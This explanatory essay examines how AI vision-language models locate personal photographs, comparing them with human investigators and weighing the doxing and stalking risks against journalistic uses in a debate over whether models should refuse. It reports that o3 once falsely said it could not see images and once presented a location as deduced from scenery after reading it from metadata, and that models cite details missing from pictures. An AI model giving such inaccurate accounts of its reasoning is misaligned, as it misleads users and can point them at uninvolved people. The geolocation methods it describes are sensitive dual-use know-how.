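# AI models that locate personal photos: how much they help doxing and stalking

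## How a place is worked out from a photograph, and how that can lead to doxing

Geolocation means working out where a photograph was taken from what it shows. People did this long before computers could. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the American explorer Frederick Cook claimed the first ascent of Denali, in Alaska, in 1906 and offered a photograph of what he said was the summit as proof. Bradford Washburn later traced the picture to a different mountain, which helped to discredit the claim. Journalists now use geolocation to check whether war footage shows the town its uploader names. Others do it for fun in the online game GeoGuessr, where players see a scene from Google Street View and try to mark its location on a world map.

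Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can also work out where a photo was taken. Some can name the city, the street or even the building in a snapshot whose file carries no location data. This helps reporters check videos, but it may also help someone find a person who does not want to be found. *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report by the London campaign group Privacy International, lists identification, tracking and gendered threats among the dangers.

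### The episode of April 2025

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) announced that those steps could now include cropping, rotating and zooming in on a user's picture, in combination with web search. The company's examples of everyday use were a photographed economics exercise and a screenshot of a software error. Within days, users were uploading photographs, asking where they had been taken, and posting the answers. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* (2025) described the fad and the accompanying worry about doxing, and PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) called the ability "slightly unnerving".

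Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, gave the fullest account in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025). He gave o3 a picture taken from the terrace of a bar in El Granada, a small town on the Californian coast, showing a bit of road, an anonymous house and some hills. The model's output began with a false statement that it could not see images. It then cropped and enlarged parts of the picture about 25 times over almost seven minutes. Its first guess was Cambria, about 200 miles away. Its second guess, El Granada's stretch of coast, was right. Willison also got impressive answers from Anthropic's Claude models, though these could not zoom.

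Other testers had less success. In TechRadar's *You can't hide from ChatGPT*, a reporter watched o3 search for several minutes and give up on one photograph. It could place a selfie no more precisely than midtown Manhattan, and reported low confidence. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten ran many trials of their own, from which the blog's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* concluded that o3 did well on places tourists photograph and badly on ordinary streets. Informal tests like these illustrate what the models were doing, but they are a poor guide to how often the models succeed, because the testers were self-selected and each used only a handful of pictures.

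The easiest way to locate a photograph is to read its metadata, the information a camera or phone stores in the image file, which sometimes includes GPS coordinates. This takes no skill, but it seldom works on pictures from the web because many platforms remove the data. OSINTCurious' *Ten Minute Tip* (2020), a guide for investigators, describes access to it as quite rare. Willison had good reason to think that o3 was not simply reading coordinates. A model with the coordinates would not have guessed Cambria first, and o3 could still locate screenshots, which carry none of the original file's data. Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, tested this further by putting false coordinates in the files. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) reports that o3 detected that a file with coordinates in suburban Bangkok showed a scene from the Andes, and discarded the coordinates.

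Willison also discovered after publishing that o3 had access to his rough location through ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini app openly used his current location in its answer. He therefore repeated the test with screenshots of photographs from Madagascar and Buenos Aires, thousands of miles away, and o3 still gave convincing answers. When someone tests a model on a picture of their own neighbourhood, a correct answer may draw on their location as well as the picture.

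The other shortcut is to search for a matching image. A tool such as Google Lens compares a picture with those in its index and returns the ones that look similar, so it works best when somebody else has already published a view of the same scene. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that Lens beat most of the AI models, though not o4-mini, in 500 tests that the investigative group Bellingcat ran in June 2025. A vision-language model can propose a region from the general look of a place, even if nobody else has photographed the scene, and then discuss whether that guess is right.

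This ability was less new in April 2025 than the headlines suggested. Tom's Hardware reports that the news site TechCrunch found GPT-4o, an older model without the picture-handling step, gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not. The release certainly made many people aware that a $20-a-month subscription could locate photographs for them. OpenAI responded that it trains its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and acts against abuse. It has since retired o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT, and newer models locate photographs more accurately.

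### How investigators do it

Open-source investigators, who work only from publicly available material, had been locating photographs by hand for well over a decade. OSINTCurious sums up the method as "extract, research, verify". The investigator notes every detail in the picture that might vary from place to place, uses these details to narrow down the region, proposes particular spots, and compares each with maps, satellite images and other people's photographs until only one fits. Ideally, a colleague then tries to disprove the result.

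Bellingcat (2023) wrote that the hard part of locating a photograph can be knowing where to start looking. Its own investigations had started from clues as varied as the colour of soil, minarets and the identity of a plant. The group built a search tool using OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map of the world, so that researchers could look for places where certain objects occur.

A case from the Libyan civil war shows the steps. In 2011 rebels were coming down from the Nafusa Mountains and capturing towns along the foot of the range, and reports of who held which towns contradicted each other. Someone posted a video of a tank driving down a wide road past a mosque and claimed that it showed the centre of Tiji. Eliot Higgins, who later founded Bellingcat, checked the claim against satellite images, as he recounts in *Building expertise through UGC verification*. The images showed only one major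 road through the town, with one mosque on it. He compared the positions of the minaret, the dome and a nearby wall with those in the video, and they matched. Once he had worked out the camera's likely position, he went through the rest of the footage and found that other details matched too.

This case required very little knowledge, because the uploader had already named the town. The only expertise involved was the idea of using satellite images, which had not occurred to Higgins before. The search also took little patience, because the town had a single main road. It did require judgement, first to decide that a minaret, a dome and a wall in the right arrangement were enough for a match, and then to look for details that might contradict it.

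The next video Higgins examined showed rebels walking through Brega, another Libyan town, with no mosque or other large landmark in view. He sketched the pattern of streets along their route and scanned the satellite image of the town until he found the same pattern, which mostly took patience. In a later investigation, of the missile launcher linked to the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, he used the direction of shadows to work out that a photograph from the town of Torez was taken at about half past twelve. Interviews with residents and other sightings on social media later supported that time, making it more reliable than an estimate from shadows alone.

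Without the uploader's claim to narrow the search, a researcher may not even know the country, and too many towns have a mosque beside a wide road to scan them all. Knowing what different places look like then matters more, and the best GeoGuessr players have memorised a great deal about this. Patterson, in a comment that appears in Willison's *4 posts tagged “geoguessing”* (2025), described a deck of flashcards with hundreds of entries on features such as road markings, poles and buildings. Some of what these players memorise is useless outside the game, such as which version of Google's camera covered which country, but much of it applies to other photographs too. In one of the expert explanations that Talreja and colleagues collected, the expert settles on Argentina, then probably the mountains near Córdoba, and finally finds one provincial road where the angles of the ridge and the road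 both fit.

Having others check a location is both part of the method and a custom among researchers. As a training guide from GIJN describes, researchers often publish the photograph next to a satellite image, with coloured boxes around the matching features, so that any reader can follow the argument and challenge it. First Draft's *Knowing where to look* also recommends finding other pictures and videos of the same location to check against. Higgins suggests that newcomers learn by re-checking a location that someone else has already worked out.

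### From matching pictures to PIGEON

Computer scientists first approached locating a photograph as a search problem. In 2008, a system called Im2GPS compared a new picture with a large collection of photographs with known coordinates and estimated its location from the most similar ones. No collection is big enough to cover the planet this way. In 2016, Google's PlaNet instead treated the task as classification, dividing the Earth into cells and training a neural network to pick the right one.

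*PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known system of this kind, which a Stanford group built in 2023. The group started from CLIP, an OpenAI model that had learned from 400 million captioned images to represent a picture and a fitting description by similar lists of numbers. They continued its training with Street View scenes and artificial captions that stated the region, the climate, the season and the side of the road on which people drive. This training adjusted the network until scenes from Gauteng and the words "Gauteng in South Africa" had similar lists of numbers, without anyone writing rules about what South Africa looks like.

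PIGEON then turns that into coordinates. The researchers drew their cells along administrative borders, since road signs and markings tend to change there, merging districts that had too few training pictures and splitting those that had too many. During training, PIGEON gives partial credit for near misses, whereas earlier classifiers treated every wrong cell as equally wrong. Each cell gets a target value of exp(−d/75), where d is how many kilometres farther its centre is from where the photograph was taken than the correct cell's centre is. The correct cell scores 1, a cell 75 km farther away scores about 0.37, and one 300 km farther away scores about 0.02. For a new picture, the system picks the five most probable cells, compares the picture with clusters of training pictures inside them, and returns the location of the best match.

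PIGEON beat one of the world's leading GeoGuessr professionals in six matches out of six. It also worked on photographs that could not have been in its training data. Schneier (2023), in *AI Is Scarily Good at Guessing the Location of Random Photos*, quotes a tester who gave it five unpublished holiday pictures. PIGEON placed a San Francisco street to within a few blocks and a Yellowstone campsite to within about 35 miles, but mistook a canyon in Idaho for one in New Zealand.

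PIGEON had limits, though, as a tool for finding a private person. It could only answer with one of about 100,000 places in its training set, and it expected four pictures covering the full circle around the camera, although a related model took single photographs. Haas and colleagues said it could not reliably make street-level predictions, and only about one guess in twenty fell within a kilometre of the true location. They did not release the trained model because of the risk of misuse. A vision-language model has none of these restrictions. It takes one ordinary snapshot, can answer with any named place, and comes as a consumer product that people buy for other reasons.

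### How vision-language models reach an answer

A vision-language model relies on the same sort of association. One part converts the picture into numbers, and another uses those numbers and the user's question to produce text. Both have learned from huge collections of images and writing in which place names are very common. This training is broader than PIGEON's, so a general model has learned not only what places look like but also about bus companies, beer brands, building regulations and the names of pubs.

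Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) describes a test in which the company's AI models had to locate Flickr photographs without search, metadata or any other tool. One picture showed a pub called the Stag's Head. Two models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, fixed on a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet answered Wellington, and Opus, after some confusion, answered Melbourne. A stronger model, Mythos 5, combined the name with other details in the picture and correctly answered Cape Town. Anthropic attributes the improvement between these generations to better vision and better knowledge of the world. Results were similarly spread for pictures that dated from after the models' training, so memory of the particular photographs does not explain the performance.

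Reasoning models explicitly work through the clues in a photograph. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, call this clue-based reasoning, in which the model picks out small visual features and combines them with what it has learned about the world. To test whether this step matters, they had models that normally answer straight away go through the clues first. On photographs that the models had already been willing to place, the share of answers within about 560 metres of the true location rose by roughly five percentage points on average, so the written-out reasoning seems to help at least some of the time.

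Models can also use tools, and the clearest description of how they do so is in Wang, Liu and colleagues' *GeoVista* (2025), which publishes a system's whole design. The model writes out a thought, then chooses either to enlarge a region of the picture or to run a web search. The program returns the enlarged detail or up to ten web sources, and the process repeats until the model gives an answer or runs out of turns. Wang and colleagues copied this method from people, who pick a few areas to inspect and then look things up.

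When Wang and colleagues trained the model by reward alone, it gave short answers and hardly used the tools, so they started instead with about 2,000 worked examples generated by another model. They then gave it 4 points for the right city, 2 for only the right state or province, 1 for only the right country, and none otherwise. When they rewarded only the right city, the model did worse and searched less. They also removed close-ups of food, indoor rooms and plain landscapes from their test set, since such pictures often contain nothing that ties them to a region.

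More recent systems also automate the comparison step. *Thinking with Map* (2026) gives a model access to place-name search, street maps and satellite images, the materials that Higgins used for Tiji. *GEO-Detective* (2026) varies its strategy according to how hard the picture looks to locate, and it can also use the older shortcut of reverse image search.

How much the tools contribute is not well settled. In *Where on Earth?* (2025), a benchmark for this task, web access improved street-level results by a modest 6.5% on average, in relative terms, and *Thinking with Map* cites researchers who think that general web search offers very little. Willison suspected that zooming helped o3 to read small details but found 25 crops for one photograph "a little performative". Anthropic's models did well without tools. Models probably find the right region mainly because of their training, while tools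 help to pinpoint the place when a picture contains a name or a detail that someone can look up.

Compared with an investigator, the models have plenty of knowledge and can run many searches, but they fail most often in judgement. *REVERSE* (2026) shows two typical failures in systems that use tools. In one, the model enlarges the wrong part of the picture, searches for that, and follows the misleading results to a wrong place. In the other, it retrieves the right place but cannot tell it from the lookalikes. OpenAI listed basic perception errors and different results on repeated tries among o3's limitations. In another of Willison's trials, a model confidently named a particular restaurant patio in the wrong town.

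What the user types also affects the answer. *GeoContext* (2026) held the photograph fixed, varied what the user said about its location, and found that models rely on such hints and will confirm false claims about a place. In the same study, 43.6% of responses named no building when models could leave it blank. That fell to 1.6% when the answer form required a building, although the photographs were no more informative. An answer that names a street and building may therefore reflect what the user demanded more than what the photograph showed.

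Higgins's colleagues at Bellingcat found that models improved dramatically at locating photos between 2023 and 2025. He compared the change to moving from a hand whisk to an electric one. The work goes faster, but someone still has to check the result. That comparison is fair for people who already know how to check. It is less reassuring for beginners, because models now also supply most of the method.

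### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Unlike the investigator's side-by-side images, a model's explanation of its answer often does not provide a chain of evidence that others can test. Talreja and colleagues asked three top GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion, to write down how they placed 500 scenes, and compared their 800 explanations with those of various models. An automatic judge gave each model a score out of 100, combining how many of its points matched the expert's and how many of the expert's points it covered.

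The experts' explanations scored about 57 when compared with each other. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored about 44. Small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored between 22 and 29. A language model given the country and city but not the picture scored 18, so the small models' explanations were little better than what one could make up from the answer alone. Getting the place right did not guarantee a good explanation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the correct country for 91% of scenes and GPT-4.1 for 78%, yet their explanations scored almost the same.

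Talreja and colleagues found that the weak explanations tended to jump to a conclusion and then defend it. Models cited details that were not in the picture, or treated a feature found in many countries as proof of one. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the result "right-answer-wrong-logic". The scores need some care because two good players may notice different things in the same scene, which is why even the experts reached only 57. The scores also measure agreement with human reasons, so they cannot show what led the model to its answer. Still, a model that cites an object missing from the picture has clearly not given its real reason.

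One of Willison's readers reported a session in which o3 presented a photo's location as a deduction from the scenery, although its intermediate reasoning showed that it had read the location from the file's metadata.

A journalist can use the explanation as a list of things to check. A person with a grudge may not check anything, and a wrong address backed by six plausible reasons can lead them to the home of someone uninvolved.

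### From the photograph to the harm

Doxing means publishing or passing on someone's identifying or locating details, such as the name behind an anonymous account, a workplace or a home address, without their consent, usually to expose them to harm. Stalking is repeated unwanted contact or surveillance that causes fear or distress. The two overlap but require different information. A doxer often starts from an account and wants a name to publish, while a stalker very often already knows the name, sometimes from having lived with the person, and wants to know where the person is now.

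The first step is to work out the place from the photograph. How much this reveals about a person depends on how precise the location is. California's privacy law treats location data as "precise" if it puts a person within a radius of 1,850 feet, about 560 metres. That circle covers about one square kilometre, which holds thousands of people in a dense city but might contain only a dozen houses in a village. A model can therefore locate a photo precisely enough to meet California's definition without identifying anyone's home.

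The risk from a photo depends on what it shows as well as how precisely someone can locate it. Luo and colleagues distinguish risk to an individual from risk to a household. A photo of a recognisable person in a café reveals where that person was at one moment, and the danger mostly passes when they leave, though a series of such photos can reveal a routine. A photo of a home or its yard stays dangerous for as long as the family lives there, whether or not anyone is in the frame. Someone who posts a selfie to show a new haircut may unintentionally create both risks.

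The next step is to connect the place to a named person. If the searcher already knows who posted the picture, this step is already done. If the poster is anonymous, the searcher still has to connect the street or building with one resident among many, or link the account to other accounts that reveal more. Intelligence services treat identifying and locating a target as separate tasks. In the terms Anthropic borrows from them, to "find" is to establish who the target is, and to "fix" is to establish where the target is and when, which is the task photographs mainly help with.

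Models can help with this link too. Anthropic had them match accounts on different platforms that belonged to the same invented person. An analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read a medium-length sample of some 37,000 words, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview model produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes. The posts were artificial, and Anthropic treats the results as suggestive only. Anthropic also observes, independently of these results, that much of people's protection from being found comes from the labour involved, since the information is often already available.

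In the last step, somebody uses the name and the place. They may publish both for strangers to act on, send threats, or go there in person. A model doesn't give them the motive, and many people who could find an address never do anything with it.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the means they already had. Measuring it requires a non-expert baseline, which is how well untrained people do the same task without the model. Luo and colleagues defined non-experts as ordinary users who can search the internet but have less than six months' experience of geolocation. Their imagined attacker starts with only public photographs and has no name, social connections or GPS data, so the experiment measures only the step from picture to place. A large gain on that step may greatly increase harm if the location was all the attacker lacked, but it may add almost none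 if the attacker already had the address or never works out which of a thousand residents took the picture.

Sometimes a stalker knows who someone is but not where they live. Luo and colleagues based some of their staged photos on one such case, that of the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka. The Times reported in 2019 that her stalker had worked out where she lived from reflections in her eyes. He did this years before chatbots could analyze photographs.

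## The case that models should refuse to locate private people's photographs

The man who found Ena Matsuoka from the reflections in her eyes went to a great deal of trouble. Few people would, and the case for refusal starts from that. Put together from several writers, it runs like this:

1. Where most people live and spend their time was never really secret. The work of searching was what protected them.
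2. AI models now do much of that work, quickly and cheaply, for anyone.
3. People who posted photographs agreed to show a haircut or a beach. They did not agree to disclose where they were.
4. If a dangerous person finds someone, the harm can be grave and nobody can undo it. Most people who ask where a photograph was taken lose very little if the model declines.

On this view, a model should decline to work out where pictures of private people, meaning people with no public role, were taken. The claims about labour, harm and loss are empirical, so evidence could disprove them. The claim about consent is mostly moral, although it depends on what people knew when they posted.

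### Who asks for refusal

The writers who supply these steps want different remedies. Justin Sherman, a scholar at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, comes closest to demanding outright refusal. In *Dear Chatbots* (2026), he wants chatbots neither to give out home addresses nor to explain how to find them, but he is concerned with users who type in a name and does not discuss photographs. *Where on Earth?* makes the most specific request about photographs. Its ethics statement suggests teaching models when to decline "fine-grained location requests", though a model trained that way could still name the country.

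Others ask only for stronger safeguards. Luo and colleagues want "privacy-related safety alignment", because they found nothing in the models to prevent the use of private details as clues. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) calls for ethical safeguards and better protection of users, but doesn't specify when a model should decline. Anthropic wants developers to build safety measures into their platforms, such as classifiers (programs that detect and block misuse). It expects these to be imperfect, and its most detailed example is about weapons development.

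According to PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo*, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper pointed instead to a bill under consideration in New York that would regulate AI systems when they do something that would be a crime if a human did it. None of these writers wants models to refuse every photograph.

### Labour as protection

In September 2026, Anthropic's red team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, wrote that much of what protects people from intelligence services "is not secrecy so much as cost". The data needed to identify and locate someone is often free online, cheap to buy or already in an agency's files, but agencies lacked enough analysts to search it and connect the pieces. If models supply that labour, individuals and small groups could do work that was previously beyond them, and large agencies could exploit data they had collected but barely used.

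The argument changes somewhat when the searcher is a stalker. An agency has to divide its analysts among many possible targets, whereas a stalker has one target and perhaps every evening for a year. Making searches slow therefore deters the most obsessive people least. It is more likely to deter someone who loses an argument with a stranger online and would give up after ten minutes of looking for the stranger's house. If the time needed falls from a weekend to ten minutes, most of the additional searchers will have passing motives like this.

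There is good evidence that models remove some of the labour of locating photographs. Anthropic's best model placed almost a quarter of ordinary Flickr photographs within a kilometre, and Luo and colleagues found that most models they tested did better than untrained people. *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (Cox, 2026) describes a more precise tool for police, Raven from Graylark Technologies, which identifies a home almost instantly from a photograph of a room. Cox concludes that Raven draws on sites such as Zillow and Airbnb, where owners publish pictures of their interiors. No detective could have compared one kitchen with every listing in a large city, even though the pictures were already public.

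Models can sometimes work out where people live from their posts as well as their photographs. Anthropic gave six models a week of anonymised tweets from each of 1,697 people, taken from a public collection from 2010, and asked where each person lived. At least one model placed 135 of them, or 8%, within a kilometre of their apparent home, although Anthropic attributed 23 of these mostly to luck. If a model refused to locate photographs but answered questions about posts, people could still use it to look for someone's home. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly, so its evaluations show that models can do the searching, but not how much more a person with bad intentions achieves as a result.

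The difficulty of locating a photo was a weak protection, but for many people it was the only one available, and losing it leaves them worse off. A short blog post, *Artificial intelligence can find your location, alarming privacy experts*, compares it to "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hoping that nobody finds out how it works. Security professionals regard this practice as unsound, and the post concludes that people who want privacy need to secure their information. A company can do that by encrypting its database, but the advice is less useful to a tenant, whose building anyone can see from the street. People can post fewer pictures, but they can't recall copies that others have saved, and they have little control over what their friends upload.

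### What people agreed to when they posted

The consent argument holds that agreeing to let others look at a photograph by posting it doesn't mean agreeing to everything a machine can infer from it. According to Privacy International, most people don't know that widely available AI tools can locate their pictures even without GPS data. Grainge and colleagues add that people lack both awareness of such inferences and control over them.

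The argument for refusal is most convincing when someone has deliberately removed the location from a photo, because a model that identifies the place overrides their choice to withhold it. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union discussed PIGEON, the Stanford system, in a story carried by the Californian broadcaster KQED. He noted that people used to be able to strip the GPS tag from a picture before posting it, but that this may not work anymore.

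Piper's own test shows that a photo can reveal where someone is even when they have knowingly disclosed very little. She gave o3 a picture of sand, waves and a cloudy sky, and it correctly guessed where her family was on holiday. PetaPixel observes that OpenAI's promise to refuse requests for "private or sensitive information" doesn't address this problem. A beach isn't private or sensitive, but its location may be all a stalker needs. A rule to refuse only photos with house numbers or faces wouldn't cover Piper's picture.

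Anthropic's test on tweets gives a rough idea of how often people are unaware of what they reveal. Of the 135 people whom models located correctly, 95 had named a place such as a dormitory, venue or street. It is hard to argue that they had not disclosed their location, though they may have expected only their followers to notice. Another 17 had revealed theirs through subtler clues such as dialect, slang and local sports teams, and the consent argument fits them much better. The clues in photographs also range from obvious, such as a street sign in the middle of the picture, to subtle, as in Piper's beach photo.

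A lack of consent isn't enough to justify refusal, because people draw conclusions from public pictures all the time without asking. Nobody needs permission to recognise a beach in a friend's photograph, and a journalist doesn't need a soldier's agreement to work out where the soldier filmed a burning village. If every such inference required consent, most open-source investigation would be wrong. Defenders of refusal can answer that they mean only private people, but then the model has to determine whose picture it is, and the image often doesn't contain that information.

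What people consent to may also change. Someone who has read about these models and still posts a view from the balcony has arguably accepted some risk. That does not apply to pictures from ten years ago that are still online, or to the children and bystanders in them. Grainge and colleagues mention research on the "privacy paradox", the finding that people say they value privacy but disclose a lot and take few precautions. They see this as a gap between what people want and what they manage to do, which seems more plausible than that people do not mind very much, since most of them have never heard of this risk.

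Privacy law gives the consent argument some support, though less than it first appears. Luo and colleagues note that European and Californian law both treat location data as personal information, and suggest that disclosing it through a model could create legal liability. But California's category of "precise geolocation", as they describe it, covers data derived from a device. A location estimated from the hills in a photo's background does not clearly fit that definition.

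### Weighing rare, grave harms against many small losses

Sherman is the most forceful of these writers about what can happen when a violent person obtains an address. He writes that for decades abusers have used companies that sell personal data to find people they then stalked, assaulted and even murdered. He says the victims are mostly women, and he also names women of color, LGBTQIA+ people and children. More recently, people planning political violence have used the same companies to find public servants. The harm is irreversible even if no attack follows, because a person cannot make a stalker forget their address and may have to move.

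Against this stands the loss to everyone else who asks. The comparison can be written down simply. Let p be the share of requests in which a refusal would prevent a serious harm, H the size of that harm, and c the average loss to the other askers. Refusing does more good than harm when

pH > (1 − p)c.

Since p is very small, this is roughly the condition that H is more than 1/p times as large as c.

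Here p is the share of requests in which refusing prevents harm. It is smaller than the share that come from malicious people, because a refusal prevents harm only if the malicious asker doesn't know the location and cannot get it some other way. Suppose, for illustration, that one asker in 10,000 means harm, that a fifth of those need the photograph to find their victim, and that refusal stops half of that fifth. Then p is one in 100,000, and refusal is worthwhile only if the harm is at least 100,000 times as bad as the average honest asker's loss. That is easily true for people who are curious about a holiday snap, because an assault is far more than 100,000 times as bad as not learning the name of a beach. It is much less clear for a newsroom trying to verify a video, or for emergency response, which OpenAI named as one of the uses of o3 and o4-mini. It is therefore plausible that most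 askers lose little, but a few could lose a lot, and they raise the average.

### Privacy International's account of the risks

Privacy International published *Nowhere to Hide?* on 25 February 2026. It came out of PRIV-LOC, a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Privacy International worked on the project with researchers at the University of Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology.

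Grainge and colleagues tested how well 25 models could locate photographs from four collections, with the metadata removed. On pictures chosen to resemble social media posts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, placing 61% within a kilometre. It placed about 19% of a collection of 3,000 Flickr photographs within a kilometre, and fewer than 12% of street scenes from around the world within even 100 kilometres.

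The 61% result shows that 2025 models were very good at placing snapshots with a legible sign, but it is weak evidence of how well they could find a private home. About 85% of the social-media-like pictures contained text, which often makes a place much easier to identify. Luo and colleagues also count this collection among those that consist mainly of public or iconic locations.

Grainge and colleagues also argue that the ability is better suited to identifying people and their surroundings than to useful work such as disaster response, because the models did well on social media pictures and badly on street scenes. If they are right, society would lose less from refusals. But the difference may be due to the text in the pictures, and the images that rescuers and journalists need to locate are often social media posts themselves.

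Privacy International infers a long list of harms from the ability. It presents covert surveillance, doxing, discriminatory policing and profiling as immediate risks. It is more tentative about effects on free expression and assembly, and about companies making money from inferred locations. A test of accuracy involves no stalkers, victims or protesters, so it can't establish how often any of this happens. The inferences are not equally strong, either:

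- **Tracking** follows fairly directly, since a model that can place one picture can place twenty from the same account.
- **Gendered threats** depend more on who stalks whom than on anything about the models. Sherman's account of data sellers suggests that women would suffer most from any new way of finding people, but it concerns bought addresses and not photographs.
- **The chilling of assembly** is the most speculative. People who expect the authorities to trace their pictures may stay away from a protest. The location of a large demonstration is usually public, though, and what endangers the participants is someone identifying them. Geolocation would matter more for a picture of a private meeting or an organiser's home.

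Refusal by consumer chatbots would also help with some of these harms more than others. It might hinder an angry former partner, but a police force can buy Raven instead. Privacy International's recommendation is broader than refusal. It calls for harmonised approaches to assessing, mitigating and governing the risks.

### Homes that anyone can already look up

The argument from labour is weaker in countries where addresses are easy to buy. In the United States, people-search sites copy public records, link them to names and sell the results, often for a few dollars or less. Sherman recounts a test in which writers at the technology site Futurism gave the chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them, and at least some of the data came from a data broker. A model that refused to locate those ten people's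 photographs would not have hidden their homes, because someone who knew their names could already get their addresses with little work.

Sherman replies that making an address even slightly easier to find matters. To read a paper record in a government office, a stalker had to know roughly where the victim lived, go there, and perhaps wait. On a people-search site, the victim's name and approximate age may be enough. In Sherman's own tests, four leading chatbots initially refused to supply an address, but Google's Gemini named people-search sites after one more question. ChatGPT described them only in general terms until he asked again. Sherman prefers ChatGPT's behaviour because it adds a step. He also concedes that an ordinary search engine would reveal the same sites, and that the companies selling the addresses are to blame. One extra question is a very small obstacle, so his reply justifies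 refusal only if refusing has almost no downside.

Defenders of refusal can better answer that people-search sites need a name and list only homes. The sites are little use to someone who has only the pictures on an anonymous account, and they don't show where a person is staying this week. They may also not yet list the new address of a woman who has left a violent partner. He already knows her name, and a photograph from her new street could tell him which town to search. The effort needed to find people in these situations still protects them, and some of them have more to lose than almost anyone else. But a snapshot from her window may look just like one from a neighbour whose address has been on sale for years, so a model that refuses to locate her picture will usually have to refuse the neighbour's too.

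## The case for leaving the ability available and relying on investigators' norms

A model that refuses to locate photos of ordinary streets will also refuse a reporter whose photo shows a missile crater in one. People who would leave the ability available begin their argument with users like this reporter. They accept that the same answer could help a stalker, but they would address that with rules about what people may do with a location, much as professional codes and the law already do for other kinds of information.

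### Why supporters would not block a general skill

The knowledge a model uses to locate a photograph has many other uses. In May 2025 an OpenAI speaker demonstrated o3 to specialists in geospatial intelligence, the analysis of maps and imagery for security purposes. Via Satellite's *OpenAI Demos Geospatial Capabilities of New Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the model identified the genus of a rabbit and the type of grass in a NASA picture, and used them to work out that the picture was taken at Cape Canaveral. The speaker stressed that OpenAI had not explicitly trained its models for this kind of work. A developer can train a model not to name the place, but could hardly remove its knowledge of rabbits and grass without making it worse at other things.

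A model also has little information about who is asking. It receives only a picture and a sentence or two, and an honest user and a stalker may send the same ones. An editor or a court can look at what the person did with the answer, which usually determines whether the request was harmful. Many other general-purpose tools are handled this way. For example, anyone may buy a telephoto lens, and the law deals with people who use one to look into bedrooms.

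The most persuasive argument for leaving the ability available is that police would keep it if the public lost it. GeoSpy, a geolocation tool from Graylark, the company behind Raven, was once free to the public. Silverman (2025), in *AI-enabled geolocation*, notes that the free version is gone and that the paid one is aimed mainly at law enforcement. 404 Media confirmed that police are buying it. If consumer chatbots also refused to locate images, police could still find out where a protester's photo was taken, but the protester could not ask a chatbot where a video of police violence was filmed. The foreword to the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide by the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, credits public images with helping investigators to "bypass government and other traditional information gatekeepers".

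Supporters can add that the skill is old and its methods are public, so refusing would mostly slow down honest people. Indicator's *Key tools and approaches for using AI in OSINT and investigations* describes going through a video frame by frame for landmarks, or running dozens of screenshots through image search, which can take a lot of time. But this is the weakest part of the case, because the work that a model saves a reporter also used to deter casual stalkers.

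Others have defended parts of this argument, but GeoPin, a company that offers photo geolocation, comes closest to defending all of it. It says that people doing important work need tools like its own, and that building them responsibly means being honest about the risks, designing them to limit potential harm, and having clear policies on acceptable use. GeoPin has a commercial interest in this position, and the safeguards it describes would do little to prevent stalking. It says that only the person who uploads a picture receives the result, but in a stalking case that person is the stalker. It also says that it cooperates with the authorities if someone believes the service was used to harm them, but this requires the victim to discover how they were found.

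Others share some of these premises without concluding that the ability should stay available. In the story KQED carried, Jay Stanley doubted that much could be done beyond being aware of what is in the background of the photos you post. Willison thought it "vitally important that people understand how easy this is". Both called for awareness, but their remarks don't settle whether a model should refuse. OpenAI promotes the ability in the statement PetaPixel reprinted, but it also trains its models to refuse some requests. Higgins's comparison with an electric whisk, which Willison (2025) quoted, doesn't support either side, because it was meant to reassure colleagues who feared for their jobs.

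### Who needs an exact place, and who needs only a region

How much a refusal would take away from honest users depends partly on how precise an answer they need.

**War footage.** In March 2026 the Tehran Times shared before-and-after images of what it presented as an American radar in Qatar. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) recounts how the German broadcaster DW worked out that the images showed an American naval base in Bahrain. The "before" image was real, but the "after" image was made with AI. Knowing the country was enough to disprove the claim about Qatar. To find out what had really happened, a checker needed to know the exact base, because other satellite images of it showed real damage from an Iranian attack. Overhead images are easier to match with a map than a street scene, but a checker with footage from the ground also needs the country to test such a claim and the exact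 place to find out what happened there.

Human-rights documentation usually requires knowing exactly where a photo or video was taken. In 2017 Bellingcat used satellite images and social media videos to locate the site of an execution, and noted what looked like blood stains in the satellite image exactly where the people had been killed. It could not have made that comparison knowing only the district.

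Rescuers responding to a disaster need to know the street or building. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, volunteers located pleas for help and mapped them for rescue teams, though mostly from text messages rather than photographs. For people who only want to check whether a flood picture is genuine, knowing the city is often enough.

Trace Labs, a Canadian non-profit, runs contests in which volunteers search public sources for information about people the police are looking for. Knowing the region where a photo was taken can help, since it may show that someone has left the province or is still near home, but somebody eventually has to visit a specific address to find them.

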